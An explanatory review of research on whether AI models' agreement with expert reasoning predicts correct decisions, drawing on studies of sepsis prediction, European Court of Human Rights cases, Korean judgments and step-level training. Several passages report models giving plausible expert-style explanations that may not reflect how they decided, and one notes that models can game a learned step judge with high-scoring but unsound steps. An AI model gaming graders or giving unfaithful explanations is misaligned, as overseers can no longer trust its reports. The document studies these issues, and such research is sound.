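# Whether agreement with expert reasoning predicts the correctness of model decisions

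## What agreement with expert reasoning is and how it is compared with correctness

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, especially large language models, now advise on medical, legal and credit cases that trained people used to decide alone, and sometimes decide the cases themselves. Researchers can check whether such a model reaches the right decision, and whether it weighs the evidence, or reasons from step to step, as human experts do. They disagree about whether agreement with expert reasoning makes a correct decision more likely.

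Suppose a hospital tests two models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 71-year-old woman arrives with a temperature of 39.4°C, a racing heart and low blood pressure. Both models predict sepsis, and she develops it within twelve hours. One model's explanation lists her temperature, pulse and blood pressure, while the other's lists her arrival by ambulance and the length of her notes. Both predictions were correct, but few clinicians would trust the two models equally with the next patient. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores models' explanations against criteria set by experts, gives a similar example.

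### Agreement, correctness and the answer key

Agreement is the similarity between a model's reasoning steps, or the weight it gives to each piece of evidence, and those of human experts. Reaching the same decision as the experts does not by itself count as agreement. A model's final decision is correct if it matches the answer key, which is whatever a study counts as the right decision.

Answer keys vary widely. For the sepsis alarm, the key is whether the patient later develops sepsis. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of specialists review 300 patient records from a public hospital in Johannesburg and used each pair's consensus diagnosis as the key. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) used the rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. In mathematics, a proof-checking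 program can supply the key without an expert.

Correctness and agreement are easy to confuse when the answer key is a court ruling or an expert consensus, because the key is itself an expert judgement. A model that predicts the court's verdict is correct by that key, but it may have reached the verdict through reasoning that does not agree with the court's.

### Validity, faithfulness and plausibility

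Agreement is easy to confuse with three other properties of a model's reasoning.

A step or chain of reasoning is valid if it is sound by the rules of its field, whether or not an expert would have used it. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, require each step to be correct under those rules, and all the steps to be consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Where possible, they want a mechanical check, such as verifying the arithmetic, instead of a reader's impression. A model may give a valid proof of a theorem by a route that no mathematician would have taken. It may also reason just as a clinician would and still be wrong, because it has copied a habit that the medical evidence does not support.

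A model's stated reasons are the evidence and steps it gives in its written explanation or visible reasoning. They are faithful if they reflect what actually produced the decision. The sepsis model that listed temperature, pulse and blood pressure might have based its decision on a blood test that a doctor had already ordered, and added the textbook signs afterwards. Its explanation would then be unfaithful, even though it agreed closely with expert reasoning.

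Nwadike and colleagues propose a test that changes a step that ought to matter and checks whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a version of it on six models and 150 questions from a medical licensing benchmark. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, cited five concepts. Deleting the facial features left its answer unchanged, but deleting the heart defect changed it. Three of its five concepts passed the test, compared with only 23.3% of concepts across all six models. The test has limits, since a deletion can garble a question, and a model may fill in the missing fact from its training.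 It measures what the answer is sensitive to but doesn't directly show the computation inside the model.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, regardless of whether it is correct or reflects the model's reasoning. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can hide a model's reliance on spurious patterns or unsupported evidence.

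The literature uses different terms for agreement with expert reasoning. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), which studies hate speech detection, and *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) use "plausibility" for one kind of agreement, the overlap between what a model highlights and what human annotators marked. Havaldar and colleagues call agreement itself "expert alignment", and other work calls it "process alignment".

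### What studies compare with experts

Some researchers infer a decision-maker's priorities from the decisions alone, without asking for reasons. They code each case as a set of cues, which are pieces of evidence such as the length of a delay or the size of a loan. A regression over many decisions then estimates how strongly, and in which direction, each cue influenced the outcome. These estimates are called fitted weights. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) fitted weights for the European Court of Human Rights and for ten language models, using 45 yes-or-no cues from 1,000 cases on the right to a fair trial. Their method derives from the lens model, a psychological framework that relates a judge's use of cues to how well the cues predict the truth.

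To compare two lists of weights they used cosine similarity, a measure from −1 to 1 of how far the lists point in the same direction, whatever their size. For lists *a* and *b* the formula is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

where the top line multiplies the weights cue by cue and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides out the overall size of each list. Take a loan officer whose weights towards refusal are 0.8 for a long loan and 0.6 for a large one. A model with weights of 0.4 and 0.3 scores 1, because the proportions are identical. A model with weights of 0.6 and −0.8 scores 0, since 0.8 × 0.6 and 0.6 × −0.8 cancel out. Among the ten models that Weller and Barkett compared with the court, before any guidance, scores ran from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, two models from the same company. Evidence that nobody has coded as a cue leaves no trace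 in such a score.

Other comparisons use the passages or features that a model marks as important. Raina and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases and compared the numbered paragraphs it cited with those the court had cited in its judgment. The model cited about 21 paragraphs per case and the court about 13. If nine paragraphs were on both lists, precision (the share of the model's citations that the court also made) would be 43%, and recall (the share of the court's citations that the model also made) would be 69%. The F1 score, the usual summary, combines the two into 0.53. The actual average F1 score was between 0.51 and 0.53, and it was not higher mainly because the model cited too many paragraphs.

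Researchers can also compare written reasoning steps. In freedom-of-expression cases, the court considers in turn whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law provided for the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students recorded whether GPT-5.4's written assessment contained each of these four steps, and scored how fully it dealt with each one, from 1 to 5, against the court's own text. The steps were nearly always present, but their content was less reliable. In a Turkish case about photocopies sent to a prisoner, the court gave weight to the unreasonable burden on prison staff of checking large amounts of such material. The model's analysis missed this point and scored 2 on the necessity step.

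### Correlation, chance and the two levels

Most studies express the relation between agreement and correctness as a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1. At 1 the two quantities always rise together, at 0 there is no consistent tendency either way, and at −1 one always falls as the other rises. Pearson's coefficient (*r*) measures how closely the relation follows a straight line, while Spearman's (ρ) uses only the rank order of the values. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, so an *r* of 0.85 corresponds to 72% and an *r* of 0.08 to less than 1%. Neither correlation would show that agreement makes decisions correct, because an easy case may well raise both.

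Accuracy also needs a baseline, which is higher when one answer is more common than the other. Half of Weller and Barkett's court cases were violations and half were not, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The court found a violation in 77% of the cases that Raina and colleagues scored, so a program that always answered "violation" would be right 77% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched that figure under two of three sets of instructions and beat it by one case under the third. When accuracy is this close to the baseline, a correct prediction is poor evidence that the model weighed anything, and a baseline this high leaves little room for even excellent reasoning to improve accuracy.

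Agreement and correctness can be correlated across models or across one model's decisions. A model-level relation holds if models with more agreement on average are also more accurate. A case-level relation holds if, among one model's decisions, those reached with more agreement are more often correct. Suppose a model with high agreement is right 85% of the time and one with low agreement is right 60% of the time. These two models show a model-level relation, but if each is right just as often when it departs from the experts' reasoning as when it follows it, there is no case-level relation. A hospital choosing which model to buy needs the model-level relation, while a doctor deciding whether to believe a particular alarm needs the case-level one.

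This probably explains part of the difference between two correlations reported for the European Court of Human Rights, 0.85 by Weller and Barkett and 0.08 by Raina and colleagues. The higher figure comes from comparing ten models, each under three sets of instructions. The lower one comes from comparing 60 answers from a single model, where correct predictions had an average reasoning score of 4.27 and wrong ones 4.20. The studies also differ in how they measure agreement and in which article of the European Convention on Human Rights they cover, so both results can be true.

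Statisticians have long warned against using a correlation between groups to infer the correlation within them, or the reverse. A classic example, discussed in *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025), comes from the American sociologist William S. Robinson, who observed in 1950 that US states with more immigrants had higher literacy. That pattern doesn't show whether the immigrants themselves were more literate. Pooling groups can even reverse the sign of a correlation. In AI research, *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) examined whether the similarity of two languages inside a model predicts how well the skill of recognising names carries over from one to the other. The correlation was −0.18 over all 396 results, but positive within each of the three models, from 0.37 to 0.60. The model with the highest similarity scores had the lowest average performance, and this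 difference between models outweighed the pattern within each model when the results were pooled.

### Why an auditor might want a substitute for correctness

An auditor can count a model's errors only when the right answers are known, and often they arrive late or never. A lender sees repayment only from the applicants it accepted, the situation that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses. A judge who detains a defendant before trial cannot learn what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the problem of "selective labels", because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. The cases with known outcomes are therefore a skewed sample. According to research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), tests of lending algorithms on approved applicants misrepresent the algorithms' accuracy for applicants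 as a whole.

In neurological recovery prediction, the treatment decision affects whether anyone observes the outcome. For patients whose outcomes are uncertain, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened.

Auditors can measure agreement at once, for refused loans as well as granted ones. Weller and Barkett recommend measuring it in audits alongside accuracy and disparities between demographic groups. Using agreement as a substitute for accuracy where accuracy is unknown goes further, and is defensible only if agreement predicts correctness at the level the auditor cares about.

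People may also want agreement for its own sake. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose among imaginary AI systems. In 5 of 16 domains, including bail and military targeting, a significant majority preferred the system that reasons like a thoughtful person. The participants were to assume that all the systems were equally accurate, so their answers don't show whether agreement predicts accuracy. Keswani and colleagues also quote the opposing view that trust should rest mainly on objective performance.

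There are three views on whether agreement with expert reasoning predicts correctness. The first is that it does. The strongest figure for this view is a correlation of 0.85 between reasoning and diagnosis scores over 3,033 outputs, reported by Bassett and colleagues, although the models that did the scoring saw the specialists' diagnoses and not their reasoning. The second view is that agreement and correctness are separate, which Havaldar and colleagues conclude from seven tasks in medicine, psychology and cosmology, and Raina and colleagues from their court cases. The third view, held by Weller and Barkett, is that the answer depends on the domain. They found a strong relation in the court's fair-trial decisions but no reliable one in German consumer credit.

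## The view that agreement predicts correctness

People who expect agreement to predict correctness base this on how experts make decisions. A judge settles several smaller questions before deciding the case, and a loan officer weighs the length of a loan against the applicant's savings and job. A model that settles the smaller questions as the judge does, or weighs the evidence as the loan officer does, should usually reach the same decision, so it should usually be right if the experts usually are.

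On this view, small mistakes matter because later steps depend on earlier ones. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that a single logical error can derail a long solution. If an answer depends on ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). At 99% per step, that rises to about 90%.

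The argument also applies to new cases. A model can do well on past cases by relying on evidence that happened to accompany the right answer. The sepsis model that relied on ambulance arrivals would be accurate in a hospital where the sickest patients come by ambulance, but much less accurate in one where their families drive them in. Fever and low blood pressure would be warning signs in both hospitals. Agreement with clinicians is therefore a reason to expect a model to stay accurate, while a good score on past cases is not enough by itself.

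This view assumes that expert reasoning leads to the right answer. That is true almost by definition when the answer key is the experts' own ruling. But when the key is a later outcome, such as a loan default, the weight experts give each factor must also match how well it predicts that outcome.

### Fitted weights at the European Court of Human Rights

The lens model represents a judgement as a weighted sum of cues, so two decision-makers who give the cues the same weights will make the same judgements, apart from chance variation and anything the cues leave out. Weller and Barkett based their measure of agreement on this idea and applied it to the court's fair-trial decisions under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

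GPT-5.4-mini first coded the 45 cues in each case, using a codebook drawn from Article 6 case law. The cues fall into nine families, including delay, access to a lawyer and the integrity of the tribunal. Each of the ten models then received a structured profile of every case and decided whether there had been a violation.

The next step was a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a violation from the cues:

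P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*₄₅*x*₄₅)).

Each *x* is a cue, rescaled so that the weights are comparable, and each *β* is the weight on that cue. A positive weight makes a finding of a violation more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Fitting the regression finds the weights that make the actual decisions most probable. Weller and Barkett used the "ridge" version, which adds a penalty for large weights so that rare or overlapping cues do not get extreme weights. They fitted it separately to the court's rulings and to each model's decisions, using the same cues. The agreement score is the cosine similarity between the court's weights and the model's.

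An invented example with three cues shows why such a score might predict correct decisions.

| | Court | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a long delay | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight on having no lawyer | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight on a biased tribunal | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Cosine similarity to the court | | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Same decision as the court | | 8 of 8 cases | 4 of 8 cases |

Each list of weights has a size of 3, since √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. For Model A, the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and dividing by 3 × 3 gives a similarity of 0.89. For Model B, the products add up to 4 + 1 − 4 = 1, which gives 0.11. Model B matches the court's weights on two of the three cues, but it counts a biased tribunal as evidence against a violation.

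Each cue counts as 1 if present and −1 if absent, and the court and both models find a violation whenever their weighted sum is above zero. For an applicant who had no lawyer and faced a biased tribunal, but whose case moved quickly, the court's sum is −2 + 1 + 2 = 1, so it finds a violation. Model A's sum is 3 and Model B's is −3, so only Model A reaches the court's decision. Across the eight possible combinations of the three cues, Model A matches the court in all eight, even though its weights are somewhat different, while Model B matches it in four, as many as random guessing would on average.

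When Weller and Barkett used the court's own fitted weights to distinguish violations from non-violations in real rulings, the AUC was 0.714. For a randomly chosen violation and non-violation, the regression therefore gives the violation the higher probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 45 cues capture only part of how the court decides, so even a model with identical weights would get many cases wrong.

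Before receiving any guidance, the ten models fell into three groups by similarity. GPT-5.4-mini, which had also coded the cues, had the highest similarity, just ahead of Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4, and all three were above 0.82. Qwen 3.6 Plus, Gemma 4 and Minimax M2.7 were between 0.59 and 0.75. In the third group, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-v3.2 were barely above zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano were below zero.

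The correlation of 0.85 between similarity and accuracy is based on 30 points, but each model contributed three of them, so they provide less independent evidence than points from 30 separate models would. Weller and Barkett found that similarity to the court tracked neither a model's price nor its performance on general benchmarks. This is some evidence that the correlation doesn't arise merely because better models are better at everything, including weighing evidence and predicting rulings.

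They also tried to change how the models weighted the cues. In one condition, they described the court's priorities before each case, describing heavily weighted cues as strong indicators and lightly weighted cues as weak ones. Similarity to the court rose for eight of the ten models, and the rise was statistically significant for three that had started further from the court. GPT-5.4-nano rose by 0.906, from −0.21 to about 0.70, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.682, and Minimax M2.7 by 0.176. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were already close to the court and barely changed.

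In the other condition, each model received a description of how its weights differed from the court's and an instruction to correct itself. This worked less reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.755, but Grok 4.1 Fast, which had been among the closest to the court, lost 0.346.

Supporters of the view value these results for their practical use. An organisation that knows its own past decisions can measure a model's agreement with them without access to the model's internal workings, choose a model accordingly, and sometimes improve a poor match by giving the model a written description of its priorities. Weller and Barkett think this works for Article 6 because the court's doctrine is public and stable enough for models to have learned much of it in training. They do not expect it to work everywhere, and their credit study gave them reason for doubt.

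### Diagnosis and clinical reasoning in Johannesburg

Fitted weights describe a decision-maker's habits over many cases, whereas Bassett and colleagues scored the written reasoning behind each diagnosis. The patient records in their study, VALID, included laboratory results, doctors' notes, scans and radiology reports. The researchers drew 139 of the 300 cases at random, with some balancing across types of illness, and chose the other 161 because the models and the ward doctors had disagreed about them. The set is therefore harder than ordinary hospital work.

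Each pair of specialists agreed on a diagnosis and wrote down its reasoning. Ten models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI received the same records and produced a diagnosis with a written justification. Scoring every output by hand would have taken over 10,000 judgements, so Bassett and colleagues used a jury of three language models. The jury gave separate ratings from 1 to 5 for the diagnosis, the reasoning, the list of alternative diagnoses and the risk to the patient. The reasoning score was meant to measure how closely the model's causal explanation, and the findings it used to tell one illness from another, matched the panel's.

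One patient with HIV had acute hepatitis B. The panel cited the sudden onset, an enlarged liver, blood tests showing a recent infection, and an ultrasound without signs of chronic disease. The model cited the same kind of blood tests, along with jaundice, a very high viral load, and an ultrasound that showed no obstruction. It added that restarting HIV treatment might have triggered the flare-up. The specialists gave its reasoning 5 out of 5. In this sense, a model can agree with experts while citing extra evidence, as long as the main argument is the same.

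In VALID, the diagnosis and reasoning scores had a correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. Knowing one score removed about 41% of the uncertainty about the other. The models' averages showed the same pattern. GPT-5.1 had the highest average on both measures, and the same four models had the lowest. But the ten average diagnosis scores were within half a point of one another, so most of the correlation came from differences between individual outputs. VALID therefore complements the Article 6 study, which compared only whole models.

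The jury's ratings were also reasonably close to the specialists'. On outputs both had scored, their ratings correlated at 0.68 for diagnosis and 0.66 for reasoning. When Bassett and colleagues had a separate panel of doctors rescore 30 outputs, its ratings correlated with the original panel's at only 0.40 and 0.31. The jury was about a point stricter than the specialists, but a uniform difference does not affect a rank correlation.

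Bassett and colleagues conclude that the tight link between the quality of diagnoses and the quality of explanations rules out superficial pattern-matching. The correlation does not establish this, because the models' written explanations may not reflect how they reached their diagnoses. The result does show that the jury rarely rated a diagnosis good and its explanation poor, or the reverse.

### Legal issue trees

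Neither correlation shows how a mistake in reasoning leads to a wrong decision. Lee, On and colleagues (2025) examined this more directly in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, using 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments, 300 of which they set aside for testing. They used a language model to turn each judgment into a tree. The top level contains the plaintiff's claim and the court's final order. The next level contains the issues the court had to settle first, each with a party's argument and the court's conclusion. The levels below that contain narrower questions, often of fact.

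In one case, a dead man's family sued an insurance company for payment under a policy that covered sudden, fortuitous and external accidents. The court had to consider each of these three conditions. Whether the death was external depended on whether the man died from something outside the body, such as choking, or from an existing medical condition. The court dismissed the claim. OpenAI's o3 made its error near the bottom of this tree of issues, where it relied on a paramedic's report and concluded that the man had choked. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a small model from the Korean company LG, never listed the three conditions.

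Lee and colleagues score each answer out of 10: 5 points for the correct final order, up to 2 for identifying the court's issues, and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them. Two groups of Korean lawyers who used this scheme to score the same 44 answers agreed closely (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-4.1, the best of the 12 models tested, averaged 5.71.

For issues that had narrower questions beneath them, the researchers then compared how often models reached the court's conclusion on the broader issue. Models did best when they correctly answered every narrower question they raised. They did much worse when they missed all the narrower questions, and worse still when they got at least one wrong. Across whole cases, answers that covered more of the court's issues and resolved more of them correctly also had the correct final order more often.

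The argument from steps predicts this, and the structure of the law provides a mechanism. If a policy pays only for external accidents, a model that mistakes the cause of death has a false premise for every conclusion that depends on it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the quality of the reasoning causally affects the final answer. Their comparison alone cannot establish this, because a complicated case makes errors more likely at every level of the tree, and they found that all parts of the score fell as the number of issues rose.

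The choice of cases also favours the view. Lee and colleagues kept only judgments in which the law determines the result, and excluded those likely to involve a judge's discretion, such as compensation for pain and suffering. Even in the cases they kept, a model can correctly dismiss a claim after getting a step wrong. The insurance claim fails if any of the three conditions fails, so a model that wrongly decided the death was not sudden would still correctly dismiss the claim.

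### The Alignment Score

Most tasks lack the built-in structure of court judgments. In *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a measure for any reasoning that a model writes out as a series of steps. They hypothesize that models often reason poorly because their steps stray from the kind of chain that people prefer, not because they are unable to reach the right conclusion.

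The Alignment Score compares a model's chain with a reference chain. A separate language model first takes every pair of steps within a chain and estimates the probability that one step follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The entropy of these three probabilities measures how uncertain the relation is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

If one relation is certain, *H* is 0. If all three are equally likely, *H* is about 1.58. A chain of three steps has three pairs and so three entropies, which the researchers rescale to add up to 1. Call the resulting list *r* for the reference chain and *p* for the model's chain, and let *m* be the average of the two. The distance between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

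*D* = ½ KL(*r* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*), where KL(*r* ‖ *m*) = Σ *r*ᵢ log(*r*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ),

and the Alignment Score is (1 − *D*) × 100. If *r* is (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) and *p* is (0.25, 0.50, 0.25), then *D* is about 0.06 with logarithms to base 2, and the score is about 94.

The score compares the pattern of uncertainty between steps, not the content of the steps. A step that certainly follows from another and a step that certainly contradicts it both have an entropy of 0, so replacing one with the other would not change the score.

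The references also differ from an expert's own reasoning. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote more than 15,000 candidate chains for school-level science questions. Wang and colleagues discarded every chain with a wrong answer, kept about 2,000 that a language model rated highly for clarity and logic, and reduced these to 1,024 after checking them themselves. Each prompt gave the tested model a reference chain as a worked example, with instructions to solve a new problem in the same style and the same number of steps, so a high score partly reflects the model's ability to follow an example.

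Across eight models, the average Alignment Score correlated with accuracy on three benchmarks: MATH (mathematics, 0.88), GPQA (graduate-level science, 0.83) and MMLU (general knowledge, 0.87). The score was computed on different questions, so these correlations suggest that it reflects something general about a model. With only eight models, though, a few can strongly influence the result. On the researchers' own three-step questions, Falcon-7B had the lowest score (73) and answered 23% correctly, while DeepSeek-R1 had the highest (87) and answered 99% correctly. The other six all scored from 77 to 80, although their accuracy ranged from 60% to 96%.

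Wang and colleagues also used the score to choose between answers. They had each model produce several chains for every question and kept the one with the highest score. Compared with the usual method of taking the most common answer, this raised the average Alignment Score by 8 points and accuracy by 0.57 percentage points. Choosing the chain with the least repetition raised the score slightly but lowered accuracy by 0.88 points. Although the score was strongly related to accuracy across models, selecting for it improved accuracy only slightly. The researchers describe the score as a diagnostic signal and warn against treating it as a guarantee of accuracy, especially in medicine.

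### Process supervision and what followed

The idea that better steps lead to better answers has influenced how developers train models as well as test them. Process supervision rewards a model for each correct step, while outcome supervision rewards it only for a correct final answer. People usually label each step by reading the solution and judging whether the step is sound, so the labels measure validity as much as agreement.

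The first thorough comparison gave the view only partial support. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models at DeepMind on school mathematics problems. Models trained to imitate human solutions gave a wrong final answer 22.3% of the time, compared with 23.5% for models trained only on final answers. The training methods differed more in how often a right answer came with faulty reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, the best model trained directly on final answers had a faulty step in 12.4% of cases, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained with feedback on steps.

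But another result from Uesato and colleagues fits the view better. They also trained a reward model to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human labels of the steps more closely than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on. On these problems, sound steps apparently predicted a correct answer so well that the reward model learned to recognise them without any step labels.

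At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more feedback, about 800,000 labels on individual steps. They used reward models to pick the best of many solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The reward model trained with feedback on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems from the MATH benchmark, clearly outperforming the one trained with feedback on final answers. The two had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment with the same solutions for both, and feedback on steps again produced the better reward model.

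They also tested the reward models on recent examinations in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics that the models could not have seen in training. The reward model trained on steps chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers and 61.3% for a simple majority vote. This is some of the best evidence that training on steps helps with unfamiliar problems, although the new questions were similar in kind to the old ones.

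Later researchers looked for cheaper and more reliable sources of feedback. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that some automated the labelling of steps, while others trained step-checkers with formal verification tools instead of human judgement. The method was harder to extend to agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, because often nobody can tell whether a single action was correct. Developers therefore estimate an action's value from how the task turned out, which means the score for a step is no longer separate evidence about the outcome. The paper also objects that a model can game a learned judge of steps by producing steps that score well but are unsound, and it proposes checks written as computer programs instead.

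Training on final answers alone became popular in mathematics and programming after the success of DeepSeek-R1. Lee and colleagues tested whether the same approach suits law. They trained one copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, only on final orders and another on the full issue-tree score. Training on final orders raised the average score from 4.02 to 4.31, while training on the full score raised it to 4.77. The copy trained on the full score also predicted the final order more accurately than the copy trained only on final orders. High costs limited Lee and colleagues to training each copy once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

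After training on the full score, the model reached the court's conclusions more often but raised fewer of the court's issues. Lee and colleagues think it learned to leave out doubtful points because a wrong answer on a narrow question does more harm than no answer.

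## The view that agreement and correctness are separate

A model can make a correct decision for reasons no expert would give. It can also give an expert's reasons without having used them to decide. People who regard agreement and correctness as separate think both happen often enough that neither is a good guide to the other.

A model can be right without expert reasoning. In early experiments on European Court of Human Rights cases, Raina and colleagues found that models had memorised cases, especially famous ones. A model that remembers a ruling can predict it without any legal analysis. A model can also do well by guessing the more common outcome where one outcome dominates, and in a long calculation two mistakes can cancel out and leave the correct answer.

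Models can also easily recite expert reasons, because textbooks, guidelines and judgments are full of them. GPT-5.4 usually went through the court's four-step test for freedom of expression even when its instructions did not mention the test. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the model having already learned standard doctrine. Before writing each assessment, the model generated an average of 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (words or parts of words) of hidden reasoning, depending on the instructions. OpenAI discloses almost none of this reasoning, so a reader cannot tell whether the written steps led to the decision.

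Training often does little to ensure that correct answers come from sound reasoning. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded correct answers and the required format regardless of what the reasoning contained. An unsound chain that ended in the right answer therefore earned the same reward as a sound one.

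People who hold this view still consider reasoning important, and Raina and colleagues rank it above accuracy. They argue that a wrong prediction may come from real ambiguity in a case or from missing information, whereas a court's legitimacy in a democracy depends on appropriate reasoning. They want researchers to assess reasoning directly instead of inferring its quality from accuracy.

### Scoring explanations with T-FIX

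Havaldar and colleagues wanted to measure agreement without asking an expert to read every explanation, so they prepared a list of criteria for each task in advance. OpenAI's o3 drafted the lists from academic literature, and ten specialists in medicine, cosmology and psychology corrected them, leaving about 90% of the draft criteria unchanged. The lists cover what experts accept as relevant to a task in general, which may differ from how an expert would reason about a particular case.

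GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scores each explanation in four stages. It first splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions. Next it removes any claim that the case record does not support or that does not help to explain the prediction. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and rates each group as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0). Finally, each claim takes the highest rating of any group it belongs to, and the score is the average over all the claims:

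score = (1/*n*) Σ *c*ᵢ,

where *n* is the number of claims and *c*ᵢ is the rating of claim *i*. Removed claims stay in the average as zeros.

Suppose a model predicts sepsis for the 71-year-old woman in the earlier example and explains: "She is elderly, with a temperature of 39.4°C and a heart rate of 118. She came by ambulance and looks distressed." Three of the nine sepsis criteria are relevant: being 65 or over, having at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body (such as a temperature above 38°C and a heart rate above 90), and having a high "shock index" (the heart rate divided by the systolic blood pressure). The record includes her arrival by ambulance but not her distress.

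| Claim | Comparison with the criteria | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| She is elderly | Partial match, because it gives no age | 0.5 |
| Her temperature is 39.4°C | Complete match for inflammation, together with her heart rate | 1 |
| Her heart rate is 118 | Complete match for inflammation, partial match for shock index | 1 |
| She came by ambulance | Matches no criterion | 0 |
| She looks distressed | Removed, because the record does not mention it | 0 |

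The score is 2.5 ÷ 5 = 0.5. Because the score uses the highest rating, the heart rate is not marked down for being only loosely relevant to the shock index. The score measures the share of claims that match expert criteria, not how many of the criteria the explanation covers. Without the second sentence, the explanation would have scored 0.83. An explanation that mentioned only her temperature and heart rate would score 1, although it would miss her low blood pressure.

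Explanations that rely on the absence of a warning sign may also score badly. In one sepsis case, the evaluator gave no credit for mentioning a raised platelet count, because the criterion concerns low platelets. In an astronomy case, it gave none for noting that an object's brightness did not vary regularly. Half the patients in the sepsis test did not meet the definition of high risk, and a good explanation for such a patient would naturally mention normal readings. The scoring could therefore hide some of the relation between agreement and correctness.

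Havaldar and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 100 cases from each of seven tasks. They used four prompts. The plain one asked for an answer and a short explanation, and the others told the model to reason step by step, to question itself, or to divide the problem into smaller questions. No prompt consistently produced the highest agreement. With the plain prompt, the six models' averages fell within these ranges:

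| Task | Agreement score | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate two properties of the universe from a map of matter | 0.74–0.90 | Mean squared error 0.04–0.10 |
| Classify an astronomical object (14 classes) | 0.63–0.89 | 4–24% correct |
| Rate the politeness of a message from 1 to 5 | 0.83–0.89 | Mean squared error 0.68–1.05 |
| Name the emotion in an online comment (28 labels) | 0.87–0.92 | 27–41% correct |
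| Mark safe and unsafe places to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.54–0.76 | Overlap with surgeons' markings 0.01–0.29 |
| Predict cardiac arrest within five minutes | 0.32–0.68 | 39–68% correct |
| Predict sepsis within twelve hours | 0.36–0.56 | 59–65% correct |

A lower squared error is better, and an overlap of 1 would be perfect. Agreement was generally higher in cosmology and psychology than in medicine. Agreement and correctness diverged widely in the astronomical classifications, where GPT-5-mini's explanations scored 0.89 on average but the model named the right class only 19% of the time. Its explanations mentioned the features that astronomers look for, such as how quickly an object brightens and fades, but usually supported the wrong answer.

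Havaldar and colleagues calculated the correlation between agreement and performance for each task and prompt. Most of the correlations were small or statistically insignificant, and they concluded that agreement and performance had no consistent association.

The researchers describe the correlation in two ways, and the strength of this finding depends on which one they used. The main text refers to the tables of averages, which contain only six models for each task and prompt. The appendix describes a correlation over the 100 individual cases, which would test the case-level relation. The researchers calculate that 100 cases give an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30. By the same method, six points would give only about an 8% chance, so the 86% figure applies only if they correlated individual cases. Even then, the chance of detecting a correlation is 52% for 0.20 and 17%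 for 0.10, so the result would be good evidence against a strong case-level relation but not against a weak one.

Poor performance on some tasks also makes a relation between agreement and correctness harder to find. Random guessing among 14 astronomical classes would be right about 7% of the time, and three of the six models scored roughly that or lower with the plain prompt. On sepsis, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the models were right about 60%. When many correct answers are lucky, even a perfect measure of reasoning cannot predict correctness well. The emotion task has a different problem, because all six models had average agreement scores close to 0.9, which leaves little variation to compare with accuracy.

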